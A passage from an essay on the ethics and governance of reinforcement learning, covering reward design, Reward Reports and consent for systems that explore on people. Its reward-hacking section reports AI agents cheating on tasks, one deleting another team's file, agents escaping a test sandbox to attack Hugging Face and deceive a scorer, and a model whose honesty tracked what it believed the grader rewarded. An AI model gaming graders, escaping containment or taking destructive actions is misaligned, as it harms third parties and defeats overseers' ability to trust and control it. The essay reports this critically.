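*What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* replies that the four principles come from common morality and so apply to engineering too. That may be right, but it only shows that a ride-hailing firm should care about its drivers, and Mittelstadt's point is that nothing obliges the firm to put them first. *Embedded ethics*, a proposal for bringing ethicists into medical AI projects, gives a better reply, which is that the problem is less severe when the AI is used within medicine. A doctor who consults a drug-dosing system still has a doctor's duties to the patient. Outside medicine, Mittelstadt's point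 holds, because even a ride-hailing company that meets all its duties under the EU AI Act may otherwise put its own interests first.

Medicine's professional norms developed over centuries, often in response to scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and may never learn how their choices affected anyone.

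A meta-analysis cited by Mittelstadt found that merely having a code of ethics made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. This weakens the argument that repeating principles helps to create a professional culture, as "do no harm" has among doctors. ISO/IEC 42001 now gives companies a standard to enforce, but certification covers an organisation's procedures and does not create a profession. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, and Gilbert and colleagues want the designers of safety-critical RL to hold credentials like those of civil engineers, but the AI Act requires neither licences nor credentials.

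Hospitals have ethics committees, professional boards and a stock of precedents, so doctors rarely have to reason directly from principles. Mittelstadt found no comparably tested way to turn principles into rules in commercial AI development. He also argued that people who agree on a principle may not agree on the rules derived from it, because each step involves a new choice that needs its own justification. This seems the strongest part of his case. For example, everyone at the walking app's company could endorse fairness and still reject the five-point limit.

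Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, propose that an independent board of experts and representatives of affected groups turn principles into specific requirements. The board would divide the system's life into stages, work out what each principle requires at each stage, and set criteria for balancing principles that conflict. Taddeo and her colleagues want the board to be independent because employees left to interpret principles may lack the expertise, or may choose whichever reading is most convenient. Their example, based on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI principles, shows how the method would work but not whether it leads to better decisions.

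Medicine's ethical theory is no more settled than that of AI. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* cites the philosophers Clouser and Gert, who objected that medicine's four principles are only names for things worth considering. Doctors manage anyway because committees and boards settle hard cases. The delays to the EU's harmonised standards also support Mittelstadt, since they occurred even though the standards bodies were working from binding legal requirements, which are far more specific than ethical principles.

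Accountability is harder to enforce in software engineering than in medicine. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and patients can sue, but a software engineer expelled by their professional association can carry on working. Mittelstadt thought in 2019 that stronger legal or professional accountability mechanisms were unlikely in the near term.

This premise is now the most dated. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) took up Mittelstadt's argument and asked who could be bound by AI rules if there was no profession to bind. The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, with fines for breaches. This is consistent with Mittelstadt's advice to hold organisations responsible rather than treat AI ethics as a matter of individual conduct. But the high-risk duties have yet to start and will not cover much of the RL in use, so many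 deployers are still bound only by general law and their own promises.

None of this refutes Mittelstadt's conclusion, which was about principles *alone*. He said they needed other things too, including binding law. His comparison is a little too favorable to medicine, since its institutions have not guaranteed ethical conduct either, as he acknowledges.

### Whether RL needs guidance of its own

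Whittlestone and colleagues think general AI guidance fits RL badly. When they wrote, most AI in use supported identifiable decisions, such as a doctor's or a stockbroker's, so human oversight could mean having someone able to intervene in each one. An RL system that adjusts a building's energy use may make too many small decisions for anyone to review usefully, even afterwards. Whittlestone and colleagues call for adapting existing principles and for a shared idea of responsible development that covers how to design rewards and how reliable a system trained mainly in simulation must be before release.

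Gilbert and colleagues argue that the main risks begin with the task's specification, and this is another reason for separate guidance. They would have designers start keeping "Reward Reports" before deployment to document choices such as the reward, how far ahead the system plans and what information it receives.

The same paper makes a good argument for technology-neutral rules. Many companies run ordinary predictive models, watch a metric such as viewing time, and have engineers adjust the models to raise it. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". A rule that covered only RL would not apply to this practice, although its effects are similar, and a company could escape the rule by leaving the last adjustment to an engineer. Outsiders often cannot tell which technique a system uses either, as the disagreement over Google's data-centre cooling shows.

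Neutral rules can still be too general. Article 26, for example, has no rule on reward signals. A sensible compromise is to base guidance on what a system does, whatever technique it uses. The EU expert group's 2020 checklist already does this by including a question, for any system that learns online, about unusual ways of scoring well. Regulators could write similar questions for systems that try actions to learn from them, or that pursue a score over a long period. Questions about feedback would then apply to a predictive model that allocates jobs and retrains every night on the results, while fewer questions would apply to a fixed policy like Meta's bidding controller. Deployers would need to know which of these features their system has, and many could find out only from the provider.

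### Why an ethical agent would not be enough

*Machine ethics* is the attempt to make machines themselves behave ethically. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work up to January 2024 that applies this idea to RL. Researchers most often change the reward so that the agent scores higher for the ethical option. Others have the agent learn from an expert's demonstrations. The tests are mostly toy problems, such as a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as wrong. Only two examples were moderately sophisticated simulations, one of electricity grids and one of financial markets. Most of the papers did not state which ethical standard they used.

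Even if this research succeeded and the walking app's agent always chose messages fairly, the company would still have to decide whether to run the app, tell users how it works, answer complaints and stop it if it caused harm. A person or an organisation must hold these duties, because a policy cannot be fined by a regulator or sued by a user.

An agent can also choose only among the options its designers provide. Nashed and colleagues describe a controller for a power plant that sets prices and decides which neighbourhoods to cut off when demand exceeds supply. The designers' choice of options can harm customers even if the controller follows its ethical rules perfectly. If the designers allow only a high price and a low one, customers will sometimes pay more than necessary because the controller cannot choose the normal price. If they group neighbourhoods together, some homes will lose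 power needlessly.

Machine ethics could help a deployer meet some of its duties, for example by ruling out actions known to be dangerous. But the deployer could often meet the same duties without building ethics into the agent, by using ordinary software limits and giving people the authority to switch it off.

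## Choosing what the system is rewarded for

A reward function lists the things that count and gives each one a weight. Anything missing from the list has a weight of zero, so whoever writes the function decides whose interests the system will serve, even if they thought they were only picking a convenient measurement.

Suppose a city lets an RL policy run the traffic lights at a busy junction and rewards it for cutting the average vehicle wait, which sensors in the road can measure. Before the change, 1,000 vehicles an hour waited 40 seconds each. Now they wait 34, a saving of 6,000 seconds an hour. The policy does this by letting pedestrians cross less often. The junction's 300 pedestrians an hour used to wait 30 seconds each and now wait 60, which adds 9,000 seconds an hour. Total waiting has grown by 3,000 seconds an hour, but the engineers see only the improved reward because nobody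 measures how long pedestrians wait.

The city left pedestrians out because the junction had sensors only for cars, not because anyone decided that pedestrians matter less than drivers. Still, the omission had the same effect as counting each second of a pedestrian's wait as w seconds of a vehicle's and setting w to zero. The new timing scores better only if 6,000 is more than 9,000w, which means w must be below two-thirds.

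The reward counts vehicles rather than the people in them, so adding sensors would not be enough to resolve the problem. A bus with 40 passengers counts as one vehicle. If the average vehicle carries 1.5 people, those people save a total of 9,000 seconds, exactly what the pedestrians lose. The city might still prefer the new timing after considering this, but residents could then ask someone to defend the decision.

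Leaving pedestrians out of the score for a traffic signal is riskier with RL than with a fixed timer, because RL searches harder for ways to raise the score. An engineer who sets a fixed timer from vehicle counts also ignores pedestrians, but compares only a few timings and probably crosses the road sometimes, so may notice if the wait is too long. An RL system tries thousands of timings and keeps whatever raises the score, and it can often do that easily by increasing harms the score omits.

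### Four design choices and their risks

Gilbert and colleagues divide the design decisions for an RL system into four kinds and link each to a risk: scoping the horizon (inappropriate flow), defining rewards (reward hacking), pruning information (regulatory capture) and training multiple agents (Goodhart's law).

The horizon is the range of space and time that the system takes into account. A policy that accounts only for its own junction can clear a queue by moving it to the next one. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) mentions Los Gatos, a Californian town whose suburban roads fill with traffic because routing algorithms recommend a short cut that stops working once many drivers take it. This can fairly be called "inappropriate flow", because it puts cars on roads that were never meant for them and harms residents outside the boundary that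 the designers drew.

Defining the reward means choosing what to measure in place of the real goal. The same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether it minimises travel time or fuel. A designer might reward a system for how long users spend on Twitter, though users presumably do not go there to stay as long as possible. Such a reward can even reward the system for changing what users want.

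Designers also leave information out to make learning easier or to protect privacy. At the junction, leaving out pedestrians hid the harm to them. *Regulatory capture* normally means that an industry has gained control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. It could happen here without any lobbying if the lights' supplier decides what the system records and the city judges the supplier by those records. The city would then conclude that the lights are a success.

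Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Several agents learning at once can cause this quickly. Suppose a separate policy controls the traffic lights at each of 20 junctions and earns reward for shortening the queue there. Each policy can improve its score by passing cars to neighbouring junctions, so every score could rise while journeys across the city get slower.

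The four categories overlap. The pedestrians' longer wait results as much from missing information as from a badly chosen reward, and a longer horizon would not have helped them. The typology is therefore more useful as a checklist before launch than for diagnosing a failure afterwards.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a system scores well without doing what its designers meant. The policy at the junction did what the city asked, though the request itself was wrong. If the sensors had covered only the last 50 metres of each approach, a policy that also controlled the lights further back could have held cars there, out of range, and the sensors would have recorded almost no waiting. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players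 by going round in circles and hitting the same targets as they reappeared.

Ten years later, the problem persists in publicly released AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate among the 20 models. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

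These results come from set tasks and have wide margins of error, so deployers cannot use them to predict how often an agent will cheat in their own workplace. But the large gaps between models suggest that the choice of supplier matters. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents in real use, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cannot be used to calculate how often reward hacking happens, since people rarely post about sessions that went well.

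Cheating can also harm outsiders. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Agents can pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents built on six leading models. After seeing a teammate's cheat pass the check, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A company that runs teams of agents might therefore do better to delete rejected work from the shared record than to leave it there with a warning.

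It is harder to tell whether a system behaves well only because it expects a high score for doing so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the *grader* (the process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a coding task.

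A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed would be rewarded. Released products may behave differently, but the result casts doubt on the common remedy of adding a penalty for a hack once it is found. The penalty may only teach the system what the grader checks. It is safer to keep at least one measure of success out of the reward and check whether it rises and falls with the score.

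### The road test near Nashville

From 14 to 18 November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES Consortium put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush on Interstate 24, near Nashville. The software controlled only the cars' speed. The aim was to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the slowdown travels backwards through the traffic. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) state in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that they wanted to save fuel for all vehicles on the road, not just the automated ones.

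Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward for a controller that they developed for this stretch of road. With their weights filled in, it is

$$r = -0.06\,\bar{E} \;-\; 0.02\,a^2 \;-\; 0.6\,G \;-\; 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

Here Ē is the average rate at which the automated car and the 24 simulated human-driven cars behind it use fuel, and a is the automated car's acceleration. G is 1 if the gap to the car in front is outside the allowed range and 0 otherwise. The last term is the gap h divided by the automated car's speed v, which gives the number of seconds it is behind the car in front. The reward omits this term when the automated car is almost stationary or very close to the car in front. An emergency brake that is not part of the reward overrides the policy when a collision is imminent.

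This reward gives unusual weight to other people. The automated car's own fuel makes up only one twenty-fifth of the fuel term, so the controller gains nothing by saving fuel in ways that make the cars behind use more. The reward also includes trade-offs that few drivers would recognise. One more second of following distance lowers it by 0.005, the same as accelerating at half a metre per second squared.

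The formula doesn't directly reward getting more cars through. Lichtlé and colleagues found in simulation that controlling 4% of cars cut fuel use by over 15% in heavy stop-and-go traffic, but that the larger gaps reduced the number of cars the road carried. This would delay drivers further back. The US Department of Energy's energy-efficiency office helped fund the project, according to the department's record of *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*. That may be one reason fuel is so prominent in the reward.

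The main beneficiaries were the people driving behind the test cars. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* estimates that one equipped car could influence up to 20 others. Those commuters had no practical way to decline except by taking another road, and no say in how much time a litre of fuel was worth. Each had little at stake, and asking thousands of them individually would have been unreasonable, but the state or a drivers' group could have discussed the trade-off between time and fuel on their behalf.

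The measured results are weaker than the publicity suggests. The clearest comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), which used roadside cameras to track the traffic around a single controlled car and found that variation in speed fell by about half up to 600 metres behind it. However, the fleet ran several kinds of controller, and that car followed a formula engineers had written by hand. For the RL cars, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of the researchers' own account, gives a provisional figure of 15–20% energy savings around the controlled vehicles. Simulated gains ranged from 3–4% better fuel economy at a bottleneck to a 25% cut in fuel use on a model of a Californian freeway with 10% of cars controlled.

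### Reward Reports

A commuter or journalist would have had to find a technical paper and read the formula to learn any of this. Gilbert, Lambert and their co-authors designed the *Reward Report* to put such choices in one document that outsiders can read. A Reward Report covers what the system is optimising and why, and its owner updates it as the system changes. Existing formats, such as the "model cards" many companies publish, describe a finished model.

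It has six sections. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the junction.

| Section | What it asks | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who owns the system, when did it start, and where can people send comments? | The city's transport department, with a public email address |
| Optimisation intent | What is the goal, which measures stand for it, and which others would reveal a failure? | Shorter waits for everyone; vehicle waits as the reward; pedestrian waits as a check |
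| Institutional interface | Who runs it, whom does it affect, and how can they object? | Drivers, bus passengers, pedestrians, the school on the corner |
| Implementation | What are the reward, sensors, data and algorithm, and their known limits? | Sensors detect vehicles only |
| Evaluation | How did the owner test it, and would the tests reveal real problems? | Simulation, then hand counts of everyone waiting |
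| System maintenance | When will the owner review it, and what has changed? | Every three months, or if pedestrians wait over 45 seconds |

The second section would probably have revealed the pedestrian problem because it calls for measures besides the reward, and the fourth section would at least have recorded the gap.

The main worked example in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. The paper explains how a chatbot can be seen as acting on an environment. The state is the conversation so far, an action is a reply, and the user's next message changes the state. Reward can come from the measures used in training and from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This framing raises questions that a description of the model alone would not raise, such as whether users who rate replies resemble those who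 don't, and how weeks of conversation might affect someone even if each reply looks harmless.

There is little public evidence that companies have adopted the format. Gilbert and colleagues set up an open repository for contributions and wrote further examples on a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic project. None of the authors worked for Meta, so the BlenderBot report is evidence only that outsiders can fill in the form, and whether deployers will do so remains untested. The EU AI Act comes closest to making something similar compulsory. Its Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to document what the system is designed to optimise for, along with their main design choices and assumptions. But this documentation is for regulators, and people living near a junction would have no right to see it.

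### Whether one number can hold several values

Standard RL needs a single reward number at each step, so the designer of the junction has to combine drivers' time and pedestrians' time somehow. RL researchers disagree about whether this loses something important.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, from perception to language. They saw no great obstacle in having several goals, since one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, or a preference for avoiding risk. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that many real problems have conflicting objectives, and that an agent should keep a separate score for each. Such an agent can adapt when people's priorities change and explain what it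 gave up. Vamplew and colleagues also thought powerful systems maximising one number would be dangerous.

A small example makes the mathematical part of the disagreement clearer. Suppose the city has three timings to choose from:

| Timing | Drivers' wait | Pedestrians' wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| B | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| C | 48 seconds | 48 seconds |

Many people would pick C as a decent compromise, but no weighting of the two groups' waits selects it. If drivers have a weight of w and pedestrians 1 − w, the weighted waits are 60 − 30w for A, 30 + 30w for B and 48 for C. C therefore beats A only if w is below 0.4 and beats B only if w is above 0.6. Alternating A and B daily would bring both groups' averages down to 45 seconds, but one group would wait a full minute each day.

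The city could instead score each timing by the longer of the two waits, which would select C. That score is still a single number, so the example counts against adding things up with fixed weights but not against scalar reward in general. However, David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no reward of the standard kind, which depends only on the current state and action, can express certain tasks. Designers can sometimes overcome this limit by adding some history to the state.

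*Reward is enough* is mainly a hypothesis about how intelligence arises, and it could be true without helping a city with its junction. If people already agree on the trade-off, a single number can usually represent it. Vamplew and colleagues are more persuasive about the earlier stage, when people still disagree and need to see what they would lose under each option. A deployer that trains on one number can still record each group's results separately, and it is hard to think of a good reason not to.

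### Who should set the reward

Deployers now set nearly all rewards. They know the system best and can correct a bad reward in an afternoon, while a regulator might need a year. They also usually carry the legal risk. But at the junction, the people who lost out were neither customers nor users, so the supplier had no commercial reason to notice them.

Gilbert and colleagues want public bodies involved from the design stage. In the United States, for example, the Department of Transportation would help set the criteria for automated traffic. Elected governments can speak for people the company overlooks, and they already decide how to share road space. But officials who do not understand a system may approve whatever its maker proposes, and a reward fixed in regulation would be hard to change after someone found a hack.

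The third possibility is to let affected people decide. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with a service that takes surplus food from shops to charities. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each built a simple model of their own priorities, such as how to weigh distance against local poverty, and the models then voted on where each delivery should go. Participants found the process fairer, and food distribution improved. The system did not use RL, but the same method could set the weights in a reward.

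Voting would not have protected the pedestrians, however. With 1,000 drivers and 300 pedestrians, the drivers would have won a vote based on self-interest by more than three to one, even though the pedestrians lost more time than the drivers gained. Participation works better when someone has already decided which groups must have a voice and what the majority may not do to them. For a public road, the government should make those decisions. The deployer could then tune the reward within those limits and publish the weights. A company choosing how its own warehouse restocks shelves needs much less of this, as long as the reward doesn't also determine how fast people have to work.

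## Consent when a system learns by trying actions on people

Even with a well-chosen reward, a reinforcement learning system that explores will sometimes give people an option it currently rates as worse. Doctors do something similar in clinical trials, but they normally need the patient's informed consent and an ethics board's approval, while companies that explore on their users normally need neither. AI ethics frameworks contain little about this difference because they mostly take their principles from the ethics of treating patients and leave out the separate code for research on patients.

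### The Belmont Report and equipoise

*The Belmont Report*, which a national commission drew up in the 1970s, is the best-known American statement of that code. It sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and achieving the best possible balance of benefit over risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits.

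Respect for persons requires informed consent, which consists of information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must explain the procedure and its purpose, risks and expected benefits, and let people withdraw at any time.

The commission also had to decide which activities need outside review. It defined *practice* as action designed solely to help a particular person, with a reasonable expectation of success, and *research* as activity that tests a hypothesis to contribute to general knowledge. The two often occur together, and the commission's rule was that any activity with an element of research should undergo review.

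Trials that assign treatments by chance must also meet a condition called *equipoise*, which is genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. A doctor who is sure that one is better should not assign treatments at random. But a trial's early results soon give its doctors a favourite. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains how the ethicist Benjamin Freedman addressed this problem in 1987. He argued that a trial can continue as long as the wider community of experts has not reached a consensus, even if the doctors running it have made up their minds.

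### The argument for consent

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) applied the Belmont principles to "autonomous experimentation", their term for what exploring systems do. In an ordinary website test, a person picks two versions and an end date, whereas an exploring system keeps choosing what to try and on whom. The five Microsoft researchers wanted designers to protect users' autonomy, minimise their risk and distribute that risk fairly. They were especially concerned about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They set out to raise questions and did not claim to have settled when a deployer must ask permission.

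The case for requiring permission can be written as an argument:

1. Trying uncertain actions on people in order to learn from the results is research on them.
2. Research on people requires their consent or an independent review.
3. An RL system that explores tries uncertain actions on people in order to learn from the results.
4. Therefore, exploring on people with an RL system requires their consent or an independent review.

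The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### Is exploration research?

The main US regulations on human research, known as the Common Rule, define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The walking app's exploration is systematic, but the company only wants to know which message to send its own users tomorrow, so it could call the exploration product improvement. Hospitals make a similar distinction. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* points out that evaluating a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement, and that random assignment may not be enough to make it research.

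Exploration doesn't fit the commission's definition of practice either. When a doctor tries two doses on one patient to see which suits them, that patient benefits from what the doctor learns. A user of the walking app who gets the apparently worse message is mostly helping other people. Practice can benefit others too, as vaccination does, but a doctor also expects a vaccine to protect the person who receives it. The app sends an exploratory message even though its predicted benefit to that user is lower than the alternative's.

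The Belmont Report cannot settle the matter, because the commission explicitly declined to make policy on social experiments and left them to a successor.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people (*Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*) without their knowledge. Some people saw fewer positive posts from friends and others saw fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, and the reverse happened for those who saw fewer negative posts, according to the original 2014 paper, quoted in *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*. The change was tiny, at around one word in a thousand.

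"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics board decided it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the Cornell researcher had seen only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern, but acknowledged that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. The experiment was therefore published without the ethics review that a university would have needed to run it.

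*Research Ethical Norms* holds that the study manipulated and harmed its subjects. The small average effect makes harm hard to demonstrate, although an average can hide a larger effect on a few vulnerable people. The complaint about consent does not depend on demonstrating harm.

If Facebook's ranking algorithm had made the same change while exploring ways to lengthen visits, users would have had the same experience, but nobody would have written a paper and the public would probably never have known. Legally, whether something is research depends on what the organisation plans to do with the knowledge, which makes no difference to the person in the experiment. Ethically, it makes more sense to count exploration as research whenever the system picks an action partly for what it will reveal and other people get most of the benefit.

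### Does all research need consent or review?

The law does not require most companies to meet the standards set for research on people. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* contrasts companies with research institutions, which must have their experiments on people reviewed. The EU AI Act generally requires informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of Annex III systems before launch, but it has no such rule for a system that keeps exploring after launch. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor argues that selling software in "continual beta" has turned its users into laboratory populations, and that regulators should widen their definition of an experiment to cover this practice.

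Even research that the Common Rule covers can go ahead without consent. A board may waive consent if the risk is minimal (no greater than in daily life), the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm anyone's rights or welfare. Some studies are exempt altogether. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* reports a test of different COVID-19 vaccination adverts on Meta's users in six countries. A University of Texas board declared the study exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent because they would see only aggregate figures. Using aggregate figures protects people's privacy but does not change what the adverts might do to them. Still, consent remains the default where a waiver is needed, since an independent board has to grant it.

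A more serious objection to requiring consent comes from Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. A hospital director doesn't ask patients before printing a safety checklist on every doctor's badge or hanging it on every wall. The objection is that the director shouldn't need to ask before trying each option with half the patients and comparing the results, because no patient would get anything that the director couldn't already have given to everyone.

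Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people and found that people often object more to a randomised comparison of two policies than to either policy imposed on everyone. On a scale where 5 meant "very appropriate", participants in the first study rated the badges 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but a randomised comparison of the two only 2.74. When the policies were two ways of encouraging employees to save for retirement, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the comparison. In the four experiments where the researchers classified participants' comments, 18% of those judging a comparison complained that nobody had been told or asked. Fewer than 1% of those judging a policy imposed on everyone made that complaint, although nobody had been asked in that case either.

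Objecting to experiments on people can leave them worse off. The education company Pearson once added encouraging messages to its teaching software in some schools but not others, and people criticised it for experimenting on students. The students who did not get the messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might well have given everyone the worse version.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that Meyer and colleagues misread their data. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is objectionable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out both at random is objectionable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. For seven of the nine scenarios, Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how participants would have rated whichever policy they liked less. The average was 3.44, against 3.48 for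 the experiment, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared. They had to construct the pairs of policy ratings artificially, because each participant in the original studies had rated only one policy. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked the same people about both policies and the experiment, and concluded that people often object to the experiment even while approving of both policies.

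The survey results can't establish whether consent is morally necessary, since people may be inconsistent or may have a reason they find hard to express. But the hospital director's argument is good wherever the deployer could properly give each option to everybody. The walking app passes this test because the company could send either message to all its users. Facebook would have found it much harder to defend hiding cheerful posts from everyone. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly think that in the best-known scandals, the public objected to a policy that was bad in itself.

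Consent therefore seems unnecessary when the system explores only actions that pass the test. But someone has to apply the test, and the company that wrote the list of actions has an interest in passing it. An independent review of the list before launch would address this conflict of interest, and would take far less effort than asking every user for consent.

### Ordinary variation and the end of uncertainty

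Much exploration stays within the variation that people already encounter, so a system that explores might not try anything meaningfully uncertain. For example, programmers using Cursor Tab see one suggested edit instead of another, as they would if a different colleague were advising them.

In one of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios, some doctors at a walk-in clinic prescribe blood-pressure drug A, others prescribe drug B, and patients see whoever is free. Chance already decides which drug a patient gets, so a trial would add little except a record of the results. Participants disliked the trial about 30% less in this setting.

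Ordinary variation is a weaker justification for trying different actions once there is good evidence that one works better. Suppose the walking app sends 1,000 people one message a day. Message B gets half of them to walk and message A gets 40%, and the app has learned to send B 90% of the time and A the other 10%. After 30 days, it has sent about 3,000 As and 27,000 Bs, enough to estimate the gap at ten percentage points, give or take two. There is no longer equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which message works better. Yet the app will keep sending A to about 100 people a day, which results in about ten fewer walks a day, or 3,650 a year.

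The designer may have a good reason for this, such as a suspicion that B will stop working in winter. If so, the company should say how quickly it expects people's responses to change and explore only as much as it needs to notice a change. Cutting exploration to 1% would reduce the loss to about one walk a day and still leave 300 A messages a month. Equipoise thus requires deployers to reduce exploration as uncertainty falls, unless someone has written down why they shouldn't, and an auditor could check whether they have complied.

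### A trial that favoured the winning treatment

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan wanted better evidence on ECMO, an artificial lung that takes blood out of a baby's body, adds oxygen and returns it. Newborns with severe lung failure had, by the usual estimate, at most a 20% chance of surviving on standard care, while reports on ECMO suggested survival of 80% or more. The doctors were unwilling to keep assigning half the babies to a treatment that seemed to be failing.

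Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure*, assigned treatments using a rule called "randomized play-the-winner". Ware describes it as drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. After each draw, the doctors put the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the baby lives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

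The first baby was randomly assigned to ECMO and lived, so the next baby's chance of being assigned to ECMO rose from 1/2 to 2/3. The second was assigned to standard care and died, which raised the chance of ECMO to 3/4. The next eight were all assigned to ECMO and lived, and by the last of them the chance had reached 10/11. After the planned ten, the doctors gave ECMO to two more babies, who also survived. In all, eleven babies received ECMO and lived, and one received standard care and died.

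The rule spared babies the losing treatment, as the doctors had intended, but this also meant that the trial produced very little evidence. Only one baby received standard care, and that baby was also the sickest in the trial. The imbalance was not a fluke. After the first two babies, if every baby on ECMO survived, there was a 3 in 11 chance that none of the remaining eight would be assigned standard care. An RL policy that quickly settles on one action likewise produces little evidence about the alternatives.

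Critics were not persuaded, because another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with the condition survived on a modified form of standard care, and because ECMO is invasive surgery with a risk of brain haemorrhage. Ware and his colleagues at two Harvard hospitals therefore started a second trial in February 1986. They assigned babies to the two treatments in roughly equal numbers until four had died on one of the treatments, then assigned everyone to the other.

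| | Lived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, assigned by chance | 6 | 4 |
| ECMO, assigned by chance | 9 | 0 |
| ECMO, after the switch | 19 | 1 |

Ware calculated that at the moment of the switch, the probability that ECMO was the worse treatment was about 1%, even if all earlier experience was ignored. He thought further random assignment would be hard to defend. The statistician Donald Berry replied that the earlier evidence was already sufficient and that assigning any baby to standard care in the second trial had been unethical.

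Berry was right that ECMO was better. A larger British trial followed in the 1990s, according to *Pediatric ECMO Research*, and *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review of four studies in which 77% of babies survived with ECMO and 44% without it. But 60% of the babies on standard care in the second trial survived, three times the rate doctors had assumed, so ECMO's advantage was smaller than its supporters believed. An adaptive rule can protect people in the current trial but still expose people in later trials to risk if it produces too little evidence to convince anyone.

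Ware also objected to adaptive designs that change the odds of receiving each treatment gradually, because for a long period an occasional patient still receives the one that already looks inferior. He preferred to keep the odds equal and then switch all patients to the treatment that looks better. A system that explores at a constant 10% rate keeps giving some people the action that looks worse for as long as it runs.

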